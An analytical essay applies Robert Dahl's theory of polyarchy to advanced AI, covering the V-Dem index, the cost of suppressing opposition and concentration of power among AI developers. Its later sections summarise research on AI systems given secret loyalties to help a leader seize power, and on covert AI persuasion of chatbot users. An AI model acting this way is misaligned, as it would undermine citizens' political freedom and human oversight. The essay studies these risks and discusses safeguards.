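# Robert Dahl's polyarchy and what advanced AI could do to pluralist democracy

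## What did Dahl mean by polyarchy?

The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1915–2014) used the word "polyarchy", from the Greek for "many" and "rule", for the form of government in countries ordinarily called democracies. In a polyarchy, nearly all adults may vote and stand for office, opponents of the government may organize openly, and voters can remove the people in power. Dahl wanted a separate word for this system because he did not think it was fully democratic.

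In *Polyarchy*, Dahl (1971) kept "democracy" for a system "completely or almost completely responsive to all its citizens", whether or not such a system has ever existed. He called the real systems that come closest to this ideal polyarchies. The ideal serves, like a perfect vacuum, as a limit against which to measure real cases. A polyarchy is thus a relatively but incompletely democratized regime, not a third kind of government halfway between democracy and dictatorship. Dahl separated the two terms because people use "democracy" both for the ideal and for the governments that partly live up to it. For example, one person calls Norway a democracy because it has free elections and rival parties, while another replies that no country is a democracy because money buys influence everywhere. Both may be right, because they are using the word in different senses.

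### From a process to a regime

The *Oxford English Dictionary* traced the word "polyarchy" to 1609 ("The Bees abhor as well Polyarchy as Anarchy") and defined it as government by many, in contrast with monarchy. Dahl (1984) recalled in his lecture *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* that he and Charles Lindblom revived the word for their book *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953). They used it to name a process, one of four methods of social control that they distinguished by who controls whom. In a hierarchy leaders control others, in bargaining leaders control one another, in polyarchy non-leaders control leaders, and the price system involves control both of leaders and by them. Dahl later found it more useful to treat polyarchy as a set of institutions.

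In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Dahl set out eight conditions for democracy, assumed that each could be scored, and defined a polyarchy as an organization that scored at least 0.5 on all eight. Some readers concluded that he saw hardly any difference between polyarchy and perfected democracy. By 1984 he had disowned the scoring as "pseudo-quantitative scholasticism".

The 1956 book also drew a more serious complaint, which Krouse (1982) reviewed at length in *Polyarchy & Participation*. Dahl had written that dictatorship is government by a minority and polyarchy is government by minorities, meaning many organized groups that bargain while most citizens stay out of politics. Critics called this an elite theory of democracy and accused Dahl of giving existing regimes the praise that belongs to the ideal. Dahl answered that he had kept the description and the ideal separate. Krouse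 sided mostly with the critics. Dahl had feared that wider participation would bring in citizens with authoritarian attitudes and weaken polyarchy, so the book in effect offered only polyarchy or dictatorship, and no fuller democracy. That reading seems fair to the early work but is less fair to the 1971 version, which made the breadth of the right to take part half of the definition, though even there Dahl counted the people entitled to participate and not the people who actually do.

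### Three opportunities and eight guarantees

The 1971 argument begins from responsiveness. For a government to go on responding to its citizens as political equals, Dahl reasoned, all full citizens need three opportunities: to formulate their preferences, to signify them to one another and to the government, and to have the government weigh them equally, whatever their content and whoever holds them. In a country of millions these opportunities depend on institutions. Dahl listed eight guarantees, and the requirements build up from one opportunity to the next:

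- To formulate preferences, citizens need freedom to form and join organizations, freedom of expression, the right to vote, alternative sources of information, and political leaders who have the right to compete for their support.
- To signify preferences, they need all of these and also eligibility for public office and free and fair elections.
- To have their preferences weighed equally, they need all seven and also institutions that make government policy depend on votes and other expressions of preference.

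Dahl thought the links between the guarantees and the opportunities were too obvious to need defending. He warned that the three opportunities are necessary for democracy but probably not sufficient.

Dahl's 1984 lecture lists seven institutions. Dahl (2015), in *On Democracy*, first published in 1998, lists six: elected officials, regular elections without much coercion, free speech on political matters, news and opinion from sources that the government does not control, the right to form independent associations, and "inclusive citizenship", which extends all these rights to every adult who lives permanently in the country. Much of the difference is in grouping, since inclusive citizenship covers both the right to vote and the right to run for office. A more substantive change is that the later list no longer requires government to respond to voters. In 1971 Dahl required institutions that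 tie policy to votes, and in 1984 he required a government that responds to voters to a relatively high degree. The six-item list requires only that the constitution give elected officials control over policy. Charles Kenney's encyclopedia entry *Polyarchy* places actual responsiveness to citizens outside the concept, which is correct for the latest list but not for the two earlier ones. By Dahl's earlier standard, a country with clean elections lacks part of what makes a polyarchy if the winners cannot, or will not, do what the voters asked.

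### Two dimensions and four corners

Dahl noticed that the eight guarantees measure two different things. Contestation is the extent to which people may openly oppose the government and compete to replace it. Inclusiveness is the share of the population entitled to take part in controlling and contesting the government. The right to vote in free elections belongs to both, because granting it to anyone at all increases contestation and granting it to more people increases inclusiveness. Dahl mapped the two dimensions on separate axes and named the corners of the map.

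| | Few may take part | Nearly all may take part |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide contestation** | Competitive oligarchy | Polyarchy |
| **Little or no contestation** | Closed hegemony | Inclusive hegemony |

Britain at the end of the eighteenth century had a highly developed system of public opposition, but only a tiny fraction of the population fully belonged to it until Parliament widened the suffrage in 1867 and 1884. Late eighteenth-century Britain therefore sits near the competitive oligarchy corner of Dahl's map. The USSR had universal suffrage but almost no contestation, which makes it an inclusive hegemony. Switzerland was harder to classify. When Dahl was writing, its system of contestation was among the most developed in the world, and few people would have denied that it was highly democratic, yet Swiss women could not vote in national elections. It belongs at the top of the map, some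 way short of the right-hand edge. Dahl called such regimes "near-polyarchies".

The two dimensions do not always matter equally. Dahl observed that a vote loses most of its significance where nobody may oppose the government, and that a country with universal suffrage and a completely repressive government would give oppositions fewer opportunities than a tolerant country with a narrow suffrage. He also stressed that the corners are extremes. Perhaps most regimes of the time fell in the unnamed middle, and the borders between "full" and "near" were arbitrary.

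Dahl's usage shows how arbitrary the threshold for full polyarchy is. Kenney dates the first full polyarchy to New Zealand in the 1890s, when women gained the vote. But in his 1971 book Dahl wrote that Europe's near-polyarchies became full ones in the three decades or so around the turn of the century and the First World War, when most European women still could not vote. By *On Democracy*, he had made universal suffrage, including for women, part of the definition.

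Dahl's scheme leaves out the further democratization of countries that are already polyarchies, because *Polyarchy* is mainly about when governments come to tolerate opposition. The scheme also applies only to whole countries. Dahl acknowledged the objection that a country may be competitive at the national level while many private associations inside it are hegemonic or oligarchic. He noted that in many modern countries people had more chance to contest and participate in city government than in trade unions, and more in trade unions than in business firms. He set the matter aside because the data for comparing countries in this way did not exist.

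### Polyarchy and pluralism

Readers often confuse polyarchy with pluralism. Dahl accepted some of the blame, since his study of New Haven, Connecticut, had used the phrase "pluralist democracy" without defining it. Polyarchy consists of institutions and enforceable rights, while organizational pluralism is the existence of many organizations, such as parties, unions, churches and business associations, that are largely independent of one another and of the state.

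In the Rokkan lecture, Dahl traced both to a change of scale. Athenian citizens governed through an assembly and had no organized political parties. Thinkers in that tradition, down to Rousseau, expected citizens to be fairly alike and distrusted factions. A nation-state is too big to govern by assembly, so it needs representatives. It is also more diverse, so its citizens disagree about more things and form groups to press their interests. Seventy years after Rousseau, Tocqueville already regarded free association as a safeguard against the tyranny of the majority.

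Dahl argued that polyarchy and independent organizations always occur together. People want organizations because organized cooperation has advantages, and large-scale democracy cannot work without independent political organizations. The rights that make up a polyarchy, such as free expression and free association, also make such organizations legal. "That they are desirable and possible makes them inevitable," Dahl concluded. As evidence, he pointed to how quickly independent groups appeared when authoritarian control slackened in Germany, Italy and Japan after the Second World War, in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and in Poland during the rise of Solidarity. In Chile and Uruguay in 1973, by contrast, the new rulers' first acts included suppressing independent political organizations.

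Dahl argued that polyarchy leads to pluralism, but he did not claim that pluralism is enough to produce polyarchy. He cited the political scientist Juan Linz's category of authoritarian regimes with "limited pluralism", which lack, for example, a range of independent political parties. So a country can have several powerful and independent organizations without being a polyarchy or becoming one.

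Dahl thought pluralism could do harm even in a polyarchy. If some interests have ready access to organizations and money and others do not, the organized can keep their advantages, including unjust ones. They can also shift the public agenda toward quick, visible benefits for a well-organized minority, at the expense of larger long-term benefits for many unorganized people. Associations may also strengthen their members' narrow interests at the expense of wider loyalties.

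In the lecture, Dahl worried most about the loss of control. He distinguished delegating authority, as when a parliament hands a decision to an agency it can overrule, from the "alienation" of authority, when the decision passes to organizations that the demos cannot in practice control. The demos is the body of people entitled to take part in collective decisions. His main example came from Rokkan's account of Norway, where winning an election rarely enabled the cabinet to force through domestic policy, and it had to bargain with labor, business and farmers. He saw the same problem, better hidden, in the "iron triangles" of congressional committees, government agencies and interest groups in the United States. Dahl admitted that the power of such organizations is an outrage by the standard of the classical ideal, but he thought the institutions of polyarchy limit it strikingly compared with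 authoritarian rule. He did not believe that anyone had found a satisfactory way to resolve this tension.

### Measuring polyarchy today

Dahl gave up on scoring polyarchy; other political scientists have since built an index on his concept. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), with headquarters at the University of Gothenburg, publishes an Electoral Democracy Index whose name in the dataset is "v2x_polyarchy". For the indicators that rest on expert judgment, V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate each one, and its latest data score 179 countries for 2025. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, describe the index as a way of measuring Dahl's institutional concept. It has five components, each running from 0 to 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S), and freedom of expression with alternative sources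 of information (E). The formula is

Index = ½ (O × C × A × S × E) + ½ (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + E/4)

Each half reflects a view about what democracy requires. Multiplication treats every component as necessary, so universal suffrage is worth little if opposition candidates may not run. Addition lets strength in one component offset weakness in another. Swiss women before 1971 had no national vote, but they could join associations, protest and read independent newspapers. Italians under Mussolini could do none of these things. Coppedge and colleagues found both views sound and gave them equal weight. Within the sum, elected officials and suffrage count half as much as the other components, because a country can score well on them by satisfying formal rules.

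If a country scores 0.9 on all five, the product is 0.590, the weighted average is 0.900 and the index is 0.745. Suppose the government then takes over the main broadcasters and prosecutes its critics, and the score for expression and information drops to 0.3 while the other scores stay the same. The product falls to 0.197, the average to 0.750 and the index to 0.473. The index drops by 0.27, compared with 0.15 for the weighted average. It also falls below 0.5, the level above which countries tend in practice to count as electoral democracies in a minimal sense. If suffrage had fallen to 0.3 instead, the index would have ended at 0.511.

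The formula also ranks Dahl's corners much as he did. A regime with zero for suffrage and full marks for everything else gets 0.44, while one with full marks for suffrage and elected officials and zero for the rest gets 0.125.

Other ways of combining the components produce scores that correlate with the official index at 0.94 to 0.99, so the choice of formula hardly affects how countries rank. It does shift the average score, and any count of democracies that relies on a cutoff is more sensitive to that shift.

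*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which uses a classification based on the same data, counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Of the democracies, 56 are electoral and 31 are liberal, meaning they also have the rule of law and effective checks on the executive. Of the autocracies, 57 are electoral and 35 are closed. Some countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies. Freedom of expression, the component that fell in the example above, has declined in 44 countries over the past decade, more than any other aspect of democracy. Dahl, using his own judgment rather than V-Dem's method, counted about two dozen inclusive polyarchies among 140 countries in 1969 and around 40 among 160 in 1984.

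### Advanced AI, superintelligence and alignment

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that can do most of the thinking work people do, up to and including superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims and values intended for it, whether by a company, a government, an individual user or the demos.

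## What makes governments tolerate opposition, and could advanced AI change it?

A polyarchy lasts only while the people in government let their opponents organize, campaign and sometimes win. In the opening chapter of *Polyarchy*, Dahl treated this toleration as a choice that depends on its expected price. He stated three axioms:

1. The less a government expects toleration to cost, the more likely it is to put up with its opponents.
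2. The more it expects suppression to cost, the more likely it is to put up with them.
3. A competitive regime becomes more likely the further the cost of suppression rises above the cost of toleration.

If a government tolerates its opponents, they may gain influence or office, and the more the two sides are in conflict, the more the government stands to lose. Suppressing them also has drawbacks, since the government has to pay police and risks strikes and revolt. Dahl looked for conditions of "mutual security," in which the government is safe because it has little to lose by tolerating the opposition, and the opposition is safe because the government would lose a lot by suppressing it.

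An example with invented numbers shows how the axioms work. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance of losing the next election, which would mean a loss of 100 units of whatever it values, and expects to make concessions worth another 10. Its expected loss from tolerating the opposition is then 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 40. To crush the opposition, it would spend 25 on police, soldiers and informers and lose 20 to strikes and unpaid taxes. It would also run a 10% risk that the troops refuse orders and the government falls. Falling this way would mean a loss of 200, because rulers who do so tend to lose more than their jobs, so the risk adds 0.1 × 200 = 20.

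| Invented costs | Today | Cheap surveillance | Machines also replace most troops | Machines also replace most workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police, soldiers, informers | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Strikes and unpaid taxes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Risk that troops refuse | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| **Cost of suppression** | **65** | **50** | **34** | **14** |
| **Cost of toleration** | **40** | **40** | **40** | **40** |
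| **Cheaper choice** | Tolerate | Tolerate | Suppress | Suppress |

Cheap surveillance alone does not make the government choose suppression, but it does so when machines cut the risk of refusal from 10% to 2%. Secure courts could reverse that choice by protecting the losers' property and freedom. If this reduced the harm of losing an election from 100 to 60, the government would lose 28 by tolerating the opposition and 34 by suppressing it, so it would choose toleration again.

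Governments do not decide whether to tolerate opposition by formal calculation, and Dahl wrote about how likely they are to tolerate it, not about a threshold. His starting point is, as he said, "more or less" self-evident, so his axioms explain little until someone shows what deters governments from suppressing opposition.

### Who controls violence and economic punishment?

In the fourth chapter of *Polyarchy*, Dahl argued that the costs of suppressing an opposition depend on the resources of each side. Governments use two kinds of resource to suppress oppositions. One is violence, usually by the army and police. The other is what he called socioeconomic sanctions, which means control over economic resources, the means of communication, education and political socialization. A government may lack these resources because they are barely available, as when the army is tiny or stays out of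 politics, or because they are so widely dispersed that no unified group has a monopoly on them. Each kind of resource may be monopolized or not, which gives four types of society.

| | Violence dispersed or neutralized | Violence monopolized |
|---|---|---|
| **Socioeconomic sanctions dispersed or neutralized** | Pluralistic order, the most favorable to competitive politics | Partly pluralistic order with repressive violence, as in Spain, Portugal and Argentina around 1970 |
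| **Socioeconomic sanctions monopolized** | Partly dominated order without repressive violence, which is rare | Centrally dominated order, the most favorable to hegemony |

Dahl suggested that the bottom left case is rare because an elite that controls the economy has no incentive to let others control the means of violence, and can usually prevent it through pay, promotions and legal authority. If he was right, a country in which AI first concentrated only economic power might not stay that way for long.

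In Dahl's historical cases, whether a government tolerated opposition depended on who could use force at home. Eighteenth-century Britain had a powerful navy, but a navy is little use against domestic opponents, and the local gentry controlled the few soldiers and police. The kind of weapon also mattered. Few medieval peasants could resist an armored knight, and a monopoly of horses and muskets helped a handful of Spaniards conquer Mexico and Peru. In America, by contrast, cheap muskets and rifles gave many people the means of coercion. AI weapons could concentrate force in a few hands, as the knight's horse and armor did, or spread it widely, as the rifle did.

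Most countries now have large, centralized armies. Dahl argued that polyarchy in these countries depends on what soldiers of all ranks believe about obeying civilians. He cited Chile's military as one that was reluctant to intervene in politics, but it overthrew the elected government two years after his book came out. The coup supports his general claim, since polyarchy ended when the army stopped holding back, but it also shows that an army's past restraint can be a poor guide to its later behavior.

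Dahl applied the same test to the economy. He argued that competitive politics requires a decentralized economy but not private ownership, which classical liberals had considered necessary. He pointed to Sweden, where government, social security and public enterprises accounted for 53% of national product in 1959. Private ownership had not preserved competitive politics in Italy, Germany or Japan.

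### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A government that wants to suppress its opponents has to find them and then get somebody to act against them. Finding them used to take a great many people. In 1989 the East German security ministry employed about 91,000 full-time staff, besides its informers, in a country of some 16 million. AI that can read messages, recognize faces and summarize what it finds could do much of this work for far less money. But the East German regime had plenty of information about its opponents and still could not count on force. On October 9, 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces massed in the city did not fire.

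Advanced AI could remove that second obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, written for the research group Forethought, argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They write about coups and not about Dahl's costs, but the step from one to the other is short. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even dictators need other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants.
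2. These people can refuse, so anyone who wants to seize power must win enough of them over.
3. AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense could take over their work.
4. Leaders could make these systems loyal to themselves alone, openly or in secret.
5. A leader with such systems would no longer need human supporters.

The Forethought report gives fully autonomous military robots as an example of systems that could have a secret loyalty. It also describes the danger that a few officials could have sole access to the most powerful capabilities. A government already in office could use the same means to stay in power, by making arrests that its police would once have refused to make.

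The third step is furthest from present reality, since no government today could run an army or a police force without people. But the argument only requires enough machines that the remaining people could no longer stop the government by refusing orders. An army could reach that point gradually, with each purchase justified by a foreign rival's drones and no single decision that looks like preparation for a coup.

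The fourth step seems weaker. A leader who replaces soldiers with AI has to trust the AI, and alignment methods are imperfect. If the systems failed or pursued aims of their own, few people would be left to restrain them. That should deter a careful leader, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, and the result could be worse than an ordinary coup. Even obedient systems need not be loyal to one person, since developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, its Claude models should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. The argument therefore depends heavily on who trains the systems and who can inspect the training.

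### Workers and taxpayers

Unarmed people can also make suppression damaging to rulers. In Dahl's account of traditional peasant societies, a small landed minority held nearly all the power, but inequality could not grow without limit because the rulers had to fear mass starvation, passive resistance, uprisings, falling harvests and, if too many people were disaffected, foreign invasion. Apart from the uprisings, these dangers restrained the minority largely because it lived off the peasants' labor and needed their help to defend the country.

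*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, considers what happens when governments no longer need their citizens' work and participation. The paper argues that the economy, the state and culture have served people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three depend on human work and participation. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, competition pushes companies and governments to adopt it, even if many of the people involved have doubts. Tax revenue then comes increasingly from AI-run production instead of wages. The state has less reason to respond to its citizens because it needs them less as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. For example, companies that employ hardly anyone can use their profits to influence the law. According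 to the paper, this could all happen without a coup or an AI that sets out to take power.

The 80,000 Hours podcast gave a more familiar version of the historical part of the argument in an interview with Davidson. It said that industrial nations needed educated and empowered citizens to remain competitive, which allowed democracy to flourish, and that AI could reverse this.

The premise most open to doubt is that governments respond to people because they need their labor. Pensioners do little paid work, but polyarchies still treat them fairly well because they vote. Norway remained a polyarchy after it grew rich from oil, even though oil revenue makes a government much less dependent on taxpayers. So political rights can outlast economic leverage. But Norway had been a polyarchy for decades before it found oil, and it still needs its workers. Pensioners vote in elections that other people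 could defend by striking or refusing orders. Neither case shows that the right to vote would survive if nearly everyone lost their leverage at once.

A polyarchy would enter this period with courts, parties and elections already in place, and citizens could use them to claim a share of what AI produces before their bargaining power declines. The argument is therefore more convincing as a warning to act early than as a prediction. It is most convincing for countries that are not polyarchies now, where people have little to bargain with except their usefulness.

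AI could also change how much a government could lose by tolerating opposition, which these arguments mostly don't address. Losing an election might matter less if AI made everyone much richer. But it would matter far more if the winners gained control of AI systems that could keep them in office, and each side would then have a stronger reason to keep the other out of power.

### Free expression, alternative information and AI persuasion

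A government that can persuade people has less need to silence them. Dahl counted control over the means of communication among the resources for suppression, and two of his eight guarantees, free expression and alternative sources of information, protect citizens against such control. A persuasive chatbot could damage what these guarantees are there to protect, citizens' opportunity to form their own preferences, without violating either guarantee.

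AI already persuades better in conversation than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three of them tested political opinion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first of these three, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further AI shifted them.

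| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI lost its lead over them only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, about 50 words every 92 seconds. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. This weakens the case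 that voters will see through dishonest AI campaigning.

In the fourth experiment, participants were asked to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary giving, which seems right. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

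*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The participants in all this work had agreed to take part in a study, whereas people outside a study can close the chat window.

A field experiment published in November, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), comes closer to ordinary use. It randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved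 attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. This is the best available evidence on covert persuasion about a single policy, and it is reassuring. It is less reassuring about a chatbot that most of a country uses, since a 1-point shift across the electorate would turn 49.5% support into 50.5%. The participants could also hear other views from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots. A government that controlled every major source of information would face none of that competition, though the guarantee of alternative information would already have failed there.

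Evidence from actual campaigns points the same way as the field experiment but is weaker. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that campaigns in the 2026 US midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, lost badly, and did worse than the polls had predicted. That does not prove the advertisements failed, since the party might have lost by more without them, and results from advertisements may not apply to conversations with AI. The response to one campaign's chatbots is more telling. The campaign used them to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. For now, campaigns have more trouble getting voters' attention than changing their minds once they are listening.

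### Could AI make suppression harder?

In his fourth chapter, Dahl adds an axiom about relative resources: a government becomes more likely to tolerate opposition as its resources for suppression decline relative to the opposition's resources. AI's effect on toleration therefore depends on what it does for citizens as well as for rulers. A small group with no paid staff could use it to read a budget, compare a politician's votes with their promises, draft a legal complaint or organize volunteers in several languages. Established parties and lobbies have long paid people for this work, so newcomers should gain the most. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that AI persuasion, if it became cheap and widely available, could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. They also warn that even if everyone had equal access, the companies supplying the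 AI could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

This argument that AI could strengthen opposition is good where opposition is already legal, but much weaker elsewhere. AI that helps citizens argue and organize does not by itself give them a way to resist force. An opposition party that can write better leaflets gains little if the police can identify everyone who reads them. A government can also order a company to cut off its critics' accounts more easily than it can confiscate every printing press.

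Rules about how companies design and sell AI could protect citizens from some kinds of manipulation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for it or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made their arguments for conspiracies far less effective, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for them.

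Specific disclosure also helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were harder to persuade on all 60 British policy issues if they first saw a notice disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions. A simple label made little difference. A legislature could require the detailed notices, but they would help most against campaigns and companies, because a government trying to manipulate its own citizens would be unlikely to enforce the rule against itself.

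The same difficulty affects the safeguards against AI-enabled coups. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. These measures correspond closely to the two ways Dahl thought a government could lose its ability to suppress opposition. Systems that refuse unlawful orders resemble an army that stays out of politics, and buying from several providers disperses control over force.

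In the invented example, a rule that kept the risk of refusal at 10% would leave suppression at 50 and toleration at 40, so the government would still tolerate its opponents even with cheap surveillance and an automated army. But the rule has to be in place before the army is automated, while soldiers and officials can still refuse to cooperate with a government that breaks it. Buying from several providers is a safeguard only if they are independent enough that one leader cannot take control of them all.

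## Do rival AI companies and states amount to a pluralist distribution of power?

Several companies and at least two major powers are building advanced AI, but counting them does not show whether power over AI is plural. If ten companies all give way to one government, the number of companies matters little. Dahl dealt with a similar problem in *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Connecticut.

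The sociologist Floyd Hunter asked well-informed Atlanta residents who the powerful people were, and concluded largely from their answers that a small group of business leaders dominated the city. Dahl thought a reputation for power proved little. In a 1958 article, he set a harder test. Anyone who believes that a ruling elite exists must identify a definite group, collect a fair sample of important decisions on which it wanted something different from other groups, and show that it regularly got its way.

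In New Haven, Dahl studied decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He judged people's influence roughly by how often they got a policy adopted or vetoed someone else's. Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, summarizes the findings before disputing them. The mayor and his aides started new programs and sold them to business, Yale and the public. Business leaders could often block proposals that hurt them directly but seldom started anything. People differed greatly in wealth, social standing, knowledge and access to office, but no group had all of these advantages. Dahl called this pattern "dispersed inequalities". Stone (2009), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, explains that Dahl attributed it to modernization. As elections became more democratic, politics became an occupation separate from business and high society, and the city's old notables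 lost control of it.

Dahl had drawn a social elite of 231 families from the guest lists of a debutante ball, and found that only 24 people belonged to both that group and his business elite of 238. Domhoff instead defined the upper class by membership in three private clubs. He found that 56% of 319 local directors and law partners belonged to at least one, as did 24 of the 25 directors of the city's largest bank. Dahl could have replied that shared clubs do not show that bankers won any arguments. Domhoff's archival evidence is more damaging because it concerns who started redevelopment. A Yale trustee had lobbied the federal government for redevelopment money, and the Chamber of Commerce fully supported the local program. One of Dahl's interviewees, a redevelopment official, had said that nothing got done without the bank's approval.

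### Issues that never reach a decision

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, argued that Dahl's method missed half of what it was meant to detect, because people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up. Mayor Richard Lee had a Citizens Action Commission, made up of prominent residents, that backed redevelopment. Dahl considered it almost powerless because it neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals, but he also noted that Lee was very good at judging what it would accept. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the same evidence would fit a commission so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. Such power need not involve a conspiracy, since people whose position nobody has ever seriously challenged may not know that they dominate.

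A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) gave the name "nondecision-making" to the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the idea confuses covert control with a more general bias in the system and does little to help empirical research. The objection has some force, since a proposal that nobody makes leaves no record. But the public record is still incomplete, and this difficulty is a reason to look for abandoned drafts and untested assumptions.

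Charles Lindblom, Dahl's former co-author, described a more specific mechanism in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, business executives decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to hire. Governments depend on the results but can rarely command them, so they offer inducements. An official who fears a recession will consider what business needs even without lobbying. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business, and no union or church has a comparable one.

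Dahl came to agree. In a new preface to *Politics, Economics, and Welfare*, published in 1976, he and Lindblom wrote that they had been wrong to treat business as an interest group like the others, only stronger. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), he proposed that employees should govern the firms they work for. But in a note to his 1984 lecture, he stood by his main finding about New Haven, that the city had changed from oligarchy to pluralism over two centuries.

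### How many developers are at the frontier?

There are few leading AI developers. In June, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

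These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. As 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes, companies already deploy some models without releasing them, so the real gap may be wider.

A short lead could also become much more valuable. Cotra argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same number of months will mean a much larger gap in capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company is three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, its system is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the ratio is 8, and if it doubles every week, the ratio is about 8,000. Rivals can therefore look evenly matched until shortly before one pulls away. 80,000 Hours says this might not happen, because the feedback loop in AI research may never start or may fizzle out, and commercial competition may keep good models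 in many hands.

### Who has overruled whom?

Dahl's test requires cases in which the parties wanted different things. The clearest so far came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1, so the executive branch blocked a leading company's most important product for 19 days. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls this a licensing system in practice.

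In an earlier dispute, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as the ability to secure favored outcomes even over resistance, which is close to Dahl's test for it. The paper treats the dispute as a warning for pluralist institutions. Competition among developers made Anthropic's refusal less effective, because a government that dislikes one supplier's conditions can turn to another.

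Companies have also gotten what they wanted. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on September 29. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. That looks like a success for the industry, but it may also suit the president, who can already block a model informally and may see little need for a regulator with its own legal powers.

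Industry money has been less successful with voters. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the troubles of a political fund that aimed to discourage AI regulation. The fund started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By mid-October it had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and groups favoring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

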